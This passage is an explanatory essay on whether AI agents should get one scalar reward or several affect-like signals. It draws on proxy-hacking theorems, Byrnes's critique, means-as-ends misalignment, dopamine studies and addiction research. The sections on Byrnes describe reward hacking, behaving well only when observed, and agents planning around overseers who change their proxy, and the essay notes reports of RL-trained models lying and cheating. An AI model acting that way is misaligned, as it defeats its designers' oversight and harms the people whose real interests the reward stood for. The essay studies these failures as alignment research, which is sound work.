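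Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. If the system optimizes a proxy containing only revenue and engagement, both rise to about 7.1 while diversity and well-being fall to 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. If the designers add diversity to the proxy, revenue and engagement rise to about 5.8 and diversity falls to the same level. Well-being still falls to 0, but the total is 17.3, higher than at the start.

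It did so because the missing attribute could not get very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where it can. They assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can then fall low enough, optimizing any fixed proxy eventually makes the person worse off without limit. This holds whether the proxy omits one attribute out of four or one out of four hundred. A household robot with readings for cleaning, danger, contamination and distress could still sacrifice all of the family's privacy for slightly cleaner floors.

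The paper's meta-review (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, recorded a concern about how well the results apply to current real settings. Real systems don't optimise forever, and for many attributes even the worst possible value is tolerable. The theorem is still useful for judging a proposed set of signals by how bad things could get in whatever respect nobody is measuring.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that a changing proxy can succeed where fixed ones fail. They define an attribute's sensitivity as

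(∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

where s is the amount of the attribute, U is the person's utility and C is the use of resources. Roughly, it is the benefit of a little more of the attribute divided by its cost. In the content example it equals 1/(2s), so the scarcest attribute is the most sensitive. Suppose the person keeps giving the robot a new proxy that contains just the most and the least sensitive attributes at that moment, and the robot leaves the others alone. Under some further assumptions about the shapes of U and C, the world then converges to the best possible state. In the example, two well-chosen attributes that change over time would reach 20, while the best fixed set of three reaches 17.3.

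This resembles a set of homeostatic drives, such as hunger and thirst, which become more pressing the longer an animal neglects them. But drives can only correct shortages that they detect, and the person in the model similarly has to watch all four attributes. The robot also has to work slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere when they change its proxy.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

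Skalse and colleagues asked when optimisation cannot go wrong. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy also gives 1 for the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is no longer hackable, because no set of rooms with a higher proxy reward has a lower true reward.

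Adding a signal can therefore make a proxy safe even though it still omits the kitchen, but adding another can make it unsafe again. If the designer adds the kitchen and gives it a weight of 3, the proxy scores a clean kitchen higher than a clean attic and bedroom, which together are worth twice as much. All three signals are correct, and only the kitchen's weight causes the failure.

A proxy is much harder to make safe when policies can act randomly. For example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy reward and a true reward of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, averages a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. Examples like this underlie Skalse and colleagues' theorem that, outside trivial cases, a proxy is completely safe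 only if it ranks every policy correctly. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy are considered.

Any weighted sum of signals is a scalar reward, so the theorem applies to it too. But a designer who keeps the scores separate can choose to accept only changes in behaviour that raise at least one score and lower none. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the measured scores with positive weights, every such change is a real improvement, even if the designer doesn't know the weights. This is an advantage of a vector, but a limited one. The robot can no longer make trade-offs, so it may get stuck at a mediocre policy that it can improve only by lowering one of the scores. The guarantee also fails if people care about something that none of the scores measures.

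Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy misranks only behaviour that the agent will never discover, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a looser test. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves a result that rules out such hacking for the rewards it repairs. By this standard, extra signals are worthwhile if they keep the agent's true reward above that of the base policy, even if they don't rank every policy correctly.

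### Rewards that see only behaviour

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes doubts that more signals of the usual kind will make powerful agents safe. He is responding to a plan by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the researchers who had argued that scalar reward is enough for intelligence. They now suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from many measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter. The user's satisfaction would adjust the mixture over time. In a podcast, Silver added that a system making paperclips could change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset people, if it understood their signals of distress and happiness.

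Byrnes replies that an AI could game all of these signals. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to make them sleep more, or force people to look happy. He adds that letting feedback choose among 100 adjustable weights doesn't help if every setting leads to dangerous behaviour.

Even if every fixed setting is bad, adjusting the settings may still help. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every fixed proxy can be disastrous in the long run, but people still reach the best outcome by switching between proxies in time. The disagreement is about whether people can keep switching. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot allows it, whereas Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to plan around its programmers as it would around any other obstacle. Byrnes also supports the claim that every setting is bad with examples rather than a proof.

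His more general objection concerns what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Suppose the household robot gains 1 point whenever it saves time by using a dirty cloth, and loses 10 if the contamination sensor notices. The sensor covers the counter but not the inside of a cupboard, so the shortcut is worth −9 on the counter and +1 in the cupboard. A value function that predicts the same value for both places will keep making errors, and learning reduces those errors by distinguishing the two places. The designers wanted to punish contamination, but the penalty applies only when the sensor detects it. A second sensor in the cupboard would help, but the same problem would remain anywhere else that no sensor covers.

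Byrnes points out that existing agents already learn exceptions to rules when these help to predict reward, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue. So an agent won't necessarily learn "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody can tell". He argues that fake opportunities to misbehave won't solve the problem either. A prisoner whom the guards have repeatedly caught and punished for trying to escape still wants to leave, and will probably walk out if a riot leaves the gate open.

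A commenter on the essay objects that the overseers needn't be perfect, only good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. The commenter adds that Byrnes assumes a hostile AI with excellent abilities while giving the AIs that monitor it plenty of weaknesses. Byrnes answers that his claim is about what the agent would want if it were sure of getting away with it. He compares the agent to a child who enjoys climbing play structures and decides he would like to go to space. The child's parents can easily keep him off a rocket, but they would struggle to stop him from wanting to go.

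The same critic argues that training rewards only what pays off within a limited time, so an agent should seek power only if power pays off that soon. Byrnes doubts that the time span of past rewards limits how far ahead an agent plans, and mentions his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. This answer relies on an analogy with human planning, so it is stronger for the brain-like agents Byrnes has in mind than for existing systems. When he wrote the essay in July 2025, he thought language models still got most of their abilities and their generally decent behaviour from imitating human text. He expected the influence of imitation to weaken as developers used more reinforcement learning, and noted that models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers were already lying and cheating.

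### Rewards that respond to thoughts

People sometimes behave well when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks this is partly because some human drives respond to thoughts as well as to visible events. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes) describes the brain as having two parts. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and amygdala, starts out largely untrained and learns during life. A "steering subsystem", in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that act as a reward function. If the steering subsystem can respond to what the learning subsystem is representing, a person can be rewarded or punished just for thinking of something.

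Byrnes uses a spider example to explain the mechanism, which *Social drives 1* calls generalisation upstream of the reward. Evolution can give an animal a crude detector for a large spider in plain view, but not for one the animal has good reason to believe is behind the sofa, because no simple pattern of light or sound corresponds to that belief. If the detector alone supplies the punishment, the animal may at first still fear the hidden spider, since the two situations resemble each other. But no punishment arrives while the spider is out of sight, so the value function gradually learns that the situation is fine. The animal could also avoid the punishment by closing its eyes.

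A predictor can learn which thoughts go with the detector's alarm, and its output can count as punishment too. The thought of a spider behind the sofa then activates the predictor, so the animal receives a real punishment and stays wary. But if every moment without a visible spider trained the predictor to expect no danger, it would soon stop responding to hidden ones. Byrnes's solution is to let it learn only when the innate detector provides a reliable training signal.

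In a household robot, a comparable signal would be based on the robot's internal representations and would lower the reward when the robot planned to contaminate food, even inside the cupboard. One such signal could cover cases that a hundred external sensors would miss. This advantage comes from what the signal measures, so it would exist even if the designer added the signal to an ordinary scalar reward.

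One reply to Byrnes's essay argues that imperfectly reading an agent's thoughts has the same weakness as imperfectly reading its behaviour: the agent could learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity without being sincere. Byrnes partly agrees, and accepts that his pessimistic argument also applies to some rewards that depend on the agent's internal state, such as curiosity. He says nobody knows how the relevant part of the human reward function works, but he thinks a solution probably exists because some very capable people are also kind.

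Researchers also disagree about how an agent's concern for its own welfare could extend to other people. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that this could happen almost by accident. An agent's representation of itself eating overlaps with its representation of somebody else eating, so a learned reward model that generalises smoothly may assign value to both. *Against empathy-by-default*, by Byrnes, disputes this. One of its objections is that the agent receives no food when somebody else eats, so further learning should correct the mistake. Supporters respond that the brain might turn these accidental predictions of reward into real rewards, positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Another commenter notes that most animals don't show general empathy, but thinks that a small amount of extra circuitry could be enough, and perhaps none in the right environment.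 If Byrnes is right, giving a robot its own distress signal will not make it care about a toddler's distress unless the designers add something that maintains the connection between the two.

### Human values as concepts with feelings attached

Kaj Sotala uses emotion for a different purpose, to explain what an AI should look for when learning a person's values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that a list of preferences is inadequate because it omits the reasons behind them. For example, American law once held that a landowner controlled the space above the land without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. An AI that knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have worked out that this change would do landowners little harm and make air travel possible.

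Sotala builds his alternative from reinforcement learning. Animals cannot observe their evolutionary fitness, so they evolved rewards for things that used to promote it, such as food, play and the avoidance of injury. To learn to predict these rewards, the brain has to group situations that call for similar predictions. Sotala suggests that these groups are concepts, that the positive or negative feelings attached to them record the predictions, and that human values are concepts with such feelings attached. The feelings depend on context, so somebody walking alone at night may suddenly dislike a familiar route.

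Emotional appraisals help group events that look nothing alike but have the same meaning for a person. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession can both cause sadness, because both involve the loss of something valued. If a household robot learned from throwing away a child's drawing that irreversible loss is bad, it might be more careful with the family's only copy of some photographs.

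Part of Sotala's evidence also supports scalar reward. He cites DeepMind's Atari-playing agent, which represented positions in Space Invaders as similar when they had similar values, even if they looked different on the screen. It learned this from the game score alone. An appraisal such as irreversible loss might help an agent group situations correctly sooner or with fewer examples, but the Atari result doesn't show that several emotional signals are necessary. Feelings can also spread to too many situations. Sotala describes how a person who is afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, then any occasion where somebody might suggest going to one.

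Sotala acknowledges that his proposal isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, and that it would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian choices in moral dilemmas. He also focuses on what people like, although wanting and liking are separate brain processes. His value learner would treat feelings as evidence about what matters to a person, and would check its plans against that person's present values. It would therefore reject a plan to rewrite somebody's brain to give them constant pleasure if the person objected to it now. A robot rewarded for the pleasure itself would not have that reason to reject the plan.

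*Emotions = Reward Functions*, a proposal on an internet forum, goes further and recommends writing each human emotion as a reward function, then comparing combinations to see which produce human-like behaviour. The discussion beneath it shows that this is difficult even for fear of heights, which is among the simpler emotions. One participant asked how a visual system could detect height well enough to trigger the fear. Another suggested combining depth perception with a downward gaze, which babies may have to learn in stages. A detector for betrayal or injustice would be much harder to write.

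### Means that become ends

In Sotala's account, some values outlast the reward that created them. People may keep valuing something that was originally useful only because it led to food or safety. This is also a reason for caution about affect-like signals, because fear and hunger are evolved proxies for survival and reproduction. An agent rewarded for satisfying these proxies may pursue them for their own sake, as in the extreme case of addiction.

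The appraisal formula for goal relevance, 1/(1 + d) for a goal at distance d, is easy to game. If a robot receives this score as a reward at every step, it gets 0.5 per step while it waits one step from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, waiting there forever gives a discounted total of 10. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the run, the robot gets more reward by staying one step away.

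Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. They define a proxy r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value function V. Apart from changes of scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β is the degree of confusion. Their example has three states. An agent waits in a common state that pays 0 until it gets an opportunity to move on, then passes through an intermediate state that costs 1 and reaches a goal that pays M. It then returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state, and lose 1 at every step.

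Suppose M is 100 and the opportunity comes once every 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for the intermediate state, because people rightly see it as progress. Completing the cycle then earns only 1.03 per step on the proxy, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. So the agent stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to this outcome if the goal is valuable enough and opportunities are rare enough.

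The standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may love vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps and take future benefits into account, the standard method can learn the value function and treat it as the reward. They expect similar failures in more complex environments where valuable goals are rarely available and intermediate states are easy to stay in, but they have proved the result only for their example.

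Designers can avoid some of these failures without giving up the extra signals. If the robot were rewarded for increases in goal relevance and penalized equally for decreases, it would have no reason to wait beside its goal. If Alice rates taste and health separately, an assistant can look for a healthy ice cream instead of serving more vegetables. But she may want health partly as a means to other things, such as hiking with her grandchildren, and the assistant could not learn that from the two ratings alone.

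## Evidence from brains, patients and addiction

Animals learn from hunger, pain and fear. These could act as several separate rewards, or the brain could combine them into one number before the animal learns from them, just as a designer can add up a robot's readings. To find out which, neuroscientists have mainly studied dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release the chemical dopamine across much of the forebrain.

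### Dopamine as a single prediction error

In the standard account, dopamine neurons broadcast the temporal-difference error. When a monkey gets unexpected juice, these neurons fire a short burst. If a light reliably comes before the juice, the burst moves to the light, and the juice no longer causes a response. If the juice then fails to arrive, the neurons' firing drops below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. The same amount of juice can cause a burst if the monkey expected less and a pause if it expected more.

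Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, defends this account and argues that the error is in units of subjective value. When monkeys were equally likely to choose a certain amount of juice or a gamble, the two options caused similar dopamine responses, even though they offered different amounts of juice on average. Getting 0.15 ml more juice than expected also caused a stronger response in the range where extra juice mattered most to the monkeys. The neurons therefore seem to track how much an animal values a reward rather than its physical size. The signal also drives learning. Rodents and monkeys repeat actions that trigger stimulation of their dopamine neurons, and mice avoid a chamber where researchers suppress these neurons.

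Dopamine neurons also respond briefly to almost any noticeable event, and slower changes in dopamine accompany movement, risk and general arousal. Schultz accepts this but thinks his main claim still holds, because the fast response to rewards has the form of a prediction error.

### When needs change

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic experiment that is hard to explain with a single stored value. Rats learned that one lever appeared before a pleasant sugar solution and another before extremely salty water. Researchers then injected them with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never experienced. The rats approached the salt lever at once, before tasting any salt in their new state. A temporal-difference learner would have stored a low value for that lever and kept it until the salt arrived and turned out better than predicted.

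The Reward Bases model gives each type of reward its own value function and its own prediction error. For reward type i, the error is

δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

and the total value of a situation is

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Here x is the current situation, x′ is the next one, rᵢ is the amount of reward of type i, and mᵢ is the animal's current need for that type. The animal factors in its needs only when it adds up the values, so a change in need changes the total immediately.

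Suppose a rat knows two feeding places. At first it is hungry and gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2. Later it is thirsty, and the weights are swapped.

| Place | Food value | Water value | Total when hungry | Total when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

A rat with separate values goes left while it is hungry and switches to the right as soon as it is thirsty. A rat that learned only the totals while it was hungry has stored 4.2 for the left and 1.6 for the right. When it becomes thirsty, it keeps going left, and the stored value for the left falls gradually from 4.2 towards 1.8. Because 1.8 is still more than 1.6, the rat never discovers that the right is now much better unless it explores. If the needs never changed, the two methods would learn the same totals, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted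 sum of the averages.

The comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary single-value learner has no information about its own hunger or thirst. With both as inputs, it could learn that the left-hand place is good when it is hungry and poor when it is thirsty. But it would need to experience both states first, and the rats had never been deprived of salt. Reward Bases can handle a new state because it assumes total value is a weighted sum. It also assumes the rats had kept a separate record of salt all along, since an animal could not revalue a nutrient it had never recorded.

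Millidge and colleagues give up part of this advantage to fit other findings. Fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it more often than an equally tasty one they had encountered when full, which suggests that need also affects learning. Their revised model therefore multiplies each error by the current need. An animal with no hunger would then learn nothing about where to find food, so it would have no food values to reweight when it became hungry.

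The salt experiment has other explanations. The rats may have remembered that the lever led to salty water and then worked out how good salty water would be now, a simple kind of planning. Or they may have stored a successor representation, a table of how often each situation tends to follow each other one, which an agent can combine with any new set of rewards. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three types of object, an agent with a successor representation did about as well as one with Reward Bases when the valuable object changed, but it had to store 1,296 numbers rather than 108. Millidge and colleagues prefer the method that needs less memory, partly because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

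### Recordings from individual neurons

If the brain computes separate errors, some dopamine neurons should respond more to food and others more to drink. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that could test this. In that experiment, Armin Lak and colleagues recorded 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey while it looked at pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. The monkey's choices in an earlier part of the experiment showed how much it valued each amount.

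The largest amounts of juice and banana were the monkey's two favourite rewards, so neurons that all carried the same error should have responded strongly to both. But across the 19 neurons, the two responses were almost uncorrelated. Two neurons fired well below their normal rate when the monkey saw the picture that signalled the largest amount of banana. In seven neurons, the effect of value depended significantly on whether the reward was juice or banana. Chance alone would produce about one such neuron, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced as many as seven.

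All 19 neurons also responded to value, and most seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network can still learn the correct separate values from such mixtures. A larger problem is that the experiment never changed how hungry or thirsty the monkey was, so the neurons might distinguish the taste or texture of the two rewards rather than the needs they satisfy. This is less likely given another study that Millidge and colleagues cite, in which separate groups of dopamine neurons became more active when food or water went directly into the stomach.

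Changing an animal's needs is a more direct test. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues simulated, rats ate their fill of either food or sucrose, then saw a lever that usually delivered one of the two. Dopamine rose less if the lever was for the reward they had just eaten, even on the first trial. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports a less clear result. Rats learned that a five-second tone came before a food pellet. They then spent half an hour with nothing to eat, with 20 grams of the same pellets, or with 20 grams of their ordinary chow. After either meal, the tone immediately triggered less dopamine release. The pellets had no special effect, so the drop probably reflected reduced hunger in general. But the pellet itself still triggered as much dopamine release as before, and the response to the tone recovered quickly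 after it was paired with pellets a few more times.

A single hunger weight on a general food value could explain why both meals had the same effect on the response to the tone, but neither version of Reward Bases explains why the responses to the tone and the pellet differed. The response to the tone should not have fallen if need does not affect the errors, and the response to the pellet should also have fallen if need multiplies them.

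### Errors about things other than value

In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), rats collected drops of chocolate or vanilla milk, which they liked equally, from two wells. When a well switched flavour but still gave the same number of drops, the value of the reward stayed the same, so an error in value alone would have been zero. Dopamine neurons still fired more, and the extra firing faded as the rats got used to the change.

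This identity prediction error shows that dopamine neurons have access to more than value, but a surprise about flavour is not a separate reward. It could help a rat learn what each well provides, so that the rat can work out what the well is worth if it later gets tired of chocolate. That would support the planning explanation of the salt experiment, as would the signal's dependence on the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, two areas that many neuroscientists associate with planning. In rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the neurons kept firing at a high rate long after the switch, as though every drop were still a surprise. In rats with damage to the hippocampus, the neurons didn't react to the switch.

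Dopamine neurons could also differ because they have different information about the situation. In a feature-specific model, all the neurons receive the same reward, but each compares it with a prediction based on only some features of the scene. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024), Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues found signals in mice that fit this model. The mice had to turn a small wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen. Before the mice had received any reward in the task, dopamine fibres in one part of the striatum, a region that helps to select actions, responded to patterns on the opposite side from the fibres. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about patterns on that side, and stimulating the fibres when those patterns appeared improved performance.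 A brain with a single reward could therefore have many different prediction errors, so the variety among dopamine neurons is not enough to show that animals have a vector reward.

Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, simulated another kind of vector. A network had to reproduce a changing pattern with four outputs, as an animal might learn a movement with several directions. It learned better when each output's error had its own dopamine signal, even though the signals mixed as the dopamine spread through the tissue. With a single signal, the network did no better than with learning in its striatum switched off. The benefit came from extra information, since only the separate signals identified which output was wrong. The simulation simply assumes that the dopamine neurons already have the four errors.

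### The common-currency view

An animal that cannot go to food and water at the same time has to choose between them. On the common-currency view, the brain makes this choice by putting all rewards on a single scale of subjective value. Schultz's measurements fit this view, and Lak and colleagues originally interpreted their recordings as evidence that dopamine neurons signal subjective value.

Reward Bases also ends with a common currency, because the total value is one number. The disagreement is about whether the conversion happens before or after learning. If it happens before, the brain stores only how good a place has been. If it happens after, the brain stores how much food and how much water the place offers, and can recalculate the place's value when the animal's needs change, as the household robot could with separate scores. But the total in Reward Bases is a weighted sum, so an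 animal that used it could never prefer the careful policy that lies in a dent in the Pareto front.

Researchers could separate the two views by recording many neurons while an animal's needs change. For example, a hungry and thirsty animal could learn a cue for watery food, then drink as much as it wants. If all the neurons signal one value, their responses to the cue should shrink similarly. If the brain keeps separate errors, neurons that mainly signal water should lose most of their response, while neurons that mainly signal food should keep theirs. Stimulating neurons would be an even better test. If researchers activated only food neurons whenever the animal visited a certain corner, an animal with separate values should later go to that corner when it was hungry, but not when it was only thirsty. An animal with a single stored value would have no reason to treat the two states differently.

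### Patients whose decisions went wrong

The claim that people need emotions to make good decisions relies heavily on patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, Colombetti (2008) describes one of them, EVR, a successful accountant who had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. He lost tissue on both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eye sockets. He still scored normally or better on tests of intelligence and memory, and gave sensible answers to questions about money and morals. In his own life, though, he put all his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, went bankrupt, lost one job after another and divorced twice. He could take hours to choose a restaurant, and he refused to throw away dead houseplants and six broken fans.

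*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) summarises Damasio's explanation. When people consider an option, their body reproduces some of the feeling that followed similar choices in the past, or their brain simulates the bodily reaction. This feeling, called a somatic marker, labels the option as promising or dangerous, so people can quickly reject most options and think carefully about the rest. On this account, EVR could still list his options but no longer had the feelings that would label them.

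A label that ranges from promising to dangerous has only one dimension, valence. Even if Damasio is right that such labels help people quickly predict how an option will turn out, his hypothesis gives little reason to think that people need several kinds of reward.

Damasio and his colleagues tested the hypothesis with the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with $2,000 of play money and pick 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. They don't know how many cards they will pick or what each deck pays.

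| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 each | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, from $25 to $75 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players preferred A and B at first but usually switched to C and D after 20 to 40 cards. Six patients with damage similar to EVR's never switched. A later experiment with seven patients and 12 healthy players measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Both groups reacted to wins and losses. Only the healthy players also reacted before picking a card, and more strongly before picking from A or B. In another experiment, the researchers interrupted players every ten cards to ask what they knew about the game. Healthy players began to react in advance and to choose better before they could explain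 why. About 30% of them never worked out the game but still played normally. Half of the patients worked it out but still chose badly.

Dunn and colleagues consider this weak evidence for the hypothesis. Players can understand the payoffs more easily than the designers assumed, so they may choose well simply because they know which decks are good. The reaction before a card from A or B could be a response to the larger sums at stake rather than a warning. There is also little evidence that bodily feedback causes people to play better.

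Tiago Maia and James McClelland had already repeated part of the experiment and concluded that players know more than Damasio's group had thought. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that the new study had tested only healthy people and had not measured skin conductance. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the healthy players' bodily reactions guided their choices.

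Colombetti's simpler objection is that the task does not require foresight. A card from deck A or B loses $25 on average, and a card from deck C or D gains $25. Somebody who cared only about the next card, and used past cards to predict it, would start with A and B and switch after a few big losses, just as healthy players do. An ordinary learner with one scalar reward could do the same, even with a discount factor of 0.

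She also points out that Damasio uses somatic markers to explain two different problems. If people need the markers to have any preferences, patients without them should deliberate endlessly, as EVR did about restaurants. Patients should instead make rash decisions, as he did about his business partner, if people need the markers to take account of long-term consequences. The gambling task tests neither idea well, because the patients had no trouble picking cards and picking good ones didn't require thinking far ahead.

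### Sutskever's analogy

In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. He was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what the equivalent of emotions would be in machine learning, Sutskever answered "some kind of a value function thing".

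Sutskever explained that a language model may work through thousands of steps before it gets a score for its solution, and that simple forms of reinforcement learning teach it nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something has gone wrong, and a good value function would give the model similarly early feedback. He suggested that evolution has hard-coded some of the ways in which emotions influence people's value function, and that emotions still work in the modern world because they are fairly simple. As an example of human learning, he described a teenager who can drive after ten hours of practice because they can sense right away how well they are driving.

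Such a value function would help an agent learn faster, but it would not necessarily give the agent better goals, because it only predicts a reward that comes from elsewhere. Sutskever said that an agent can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, just more slowly. He considers the poor generalisation of current models a more fundamental problem. Emotions would help specify values only if they also supplied some of the reward, as pain does.

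The essay *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) questions Sutskever's reading of the case, because the man may have lost only some of his emotions and the injury may also have damaged his reasoning. The essay also rejects the idea that emotions are simple, and mentions that most people would struggle to explain how shame differs from guilt, or envy from jealousy.

The gambling experiments support the doubt about a complete loss of emotion, since patients with similar decision problems still reacted to wins and losses. But the patients seemed to respond to rewards only when they came, without predicting them beforehand. This fits Sutskever's analogy, because losing a value function would have the same effect. It doesn't rule out damage to other abilities, since surgery and strokes destroy tissue regardless of its function.

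### Addiction

Sutskever mentioned two exceptions to the rule that human feelings are reliable, hunger and addiction. He said that hunger is a poor guide now that food is abundant, and that people's value function is very robust "with a few exceptions around addiction". Both are serious problems for the idea that several affect-like signals would prevent reward hacking. Someone with an addiction may feel hunger, pain, shame and fear of losing a job, and still take the drug. The drug raises the proxy, pleasure, without helping the person survive or reproduce.

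Schultz explains addiction in terms of the prediction error. Suppose that a normal reward is worth 10 and that the brain raises its prediction by a tenth of each error. The prediction rises from 0 to 1, then to 1.9, and approaches 10 as the errors shrink toward zero. But drugs cause surges of dopamine that mimic a positive error. If a drug always added a surge of 5 that no prediction could cancel, the prediction would rise by at least 0.5 with every dose, without limit. Real brains must have some limit, but a drug could still come to seem more valuable than anything else in this way, even if it did the person no good.

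Splitting the value function into food, water and company would not prevent this. If the drug acted on just one of the errors, the corresponding value could grow until it dominated the weighted sum. Taking the minimum of the values would protect against a drug that inflated only one value, but not against a drug that inflated them all.

Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, produced something like addiction in fruit flies. Flies are a good test case because they have different dopamine neurons for different rewards, such as sugar, water and courtship, and a smaller group for punishment. The researchers gave hungry flies one odour with dried sugar and another odour with nothing. The flies then chose between two arms of a maze, one with the sugar odour and 90-volt shocks and the other with the second odour and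 no shocks. The longer the test lasted, the more flies avoided the shocks.

Other flies had a light-sensitive protein in about 130 dopamine neurons, most of which signal reward. The researchers replaced these flies' sugar with red light, which activated the neurons directly. About half of the flies then chose the electrified arm, whether the test lasted 15 seconds or a minute. Shocking them during training as well did not put them off the odour. In another test, one arm had the odour and bare filter paper, and the other had sugar. Most of the hungry flies went to the paper.

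The odour had evidently gained a very high predicted value, but the flies had also become less sensitive to punishment. Two minutes of red light without any odour made them worse at avoiding shocks, an effect that lasted at least ten minutes but was gone within an hour. Suppressing the punishment neurons directly also made flies avoid shocks less, but two minutes of access to sugar did not. The light also made hungry flies less interested in sugar, as if they had already eaten.

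The flies had separate signals for reward and punishment, but strong activity in the reward neurons weakened the signal that should have kept the flies away from the shocks. In a robot built the same way, the danger reading could drop whenever the cleaning score was very high.

Activating two groups of reward neurons was enough to produce the behaviour, provided that the researchers activated enough neurons in both. These flies pursued the odour even when they were full, so their current needs no longer controlled what they wanted. Jovanoski and colleagues suspect that the light imitated several kinds of reward at once, which sugar alone does not do. However, when the researchers also activated a third group of reward neurons, the flies were less attracted to the odour.

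The researchers exposed this weakness by altering the flies' neurons and switching on the light, so the flies did not find it themselves. With sugar, the flies' separate signals worked properly. However, Jovanoski and colleagues cite earlier work in which flies that had learned to associate an odour with alcohol also pursued the odour despite shocks. People discovered alcohol and opium on their own, and a capable AI system might similarly find inputs that its designers never considered. None of this shows whether having several signals makes animals harder or easier to addict, because nobody has an animal with only one signal to compare them with.

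### From evolved brains to engineered training

Most of this evidence is limited because researchers can't compare a normal rat with one that has the same brain but only one reward, and brain damage never removes just one signal. They can make this comparison in simulation, using agents with separate needs. A method can also be useful to engineers even if brains don't use it. Reward Bases, for example, adapted quickly to new priorities in the simulated room, and that result doesn't depend on whether rats learn the same way.

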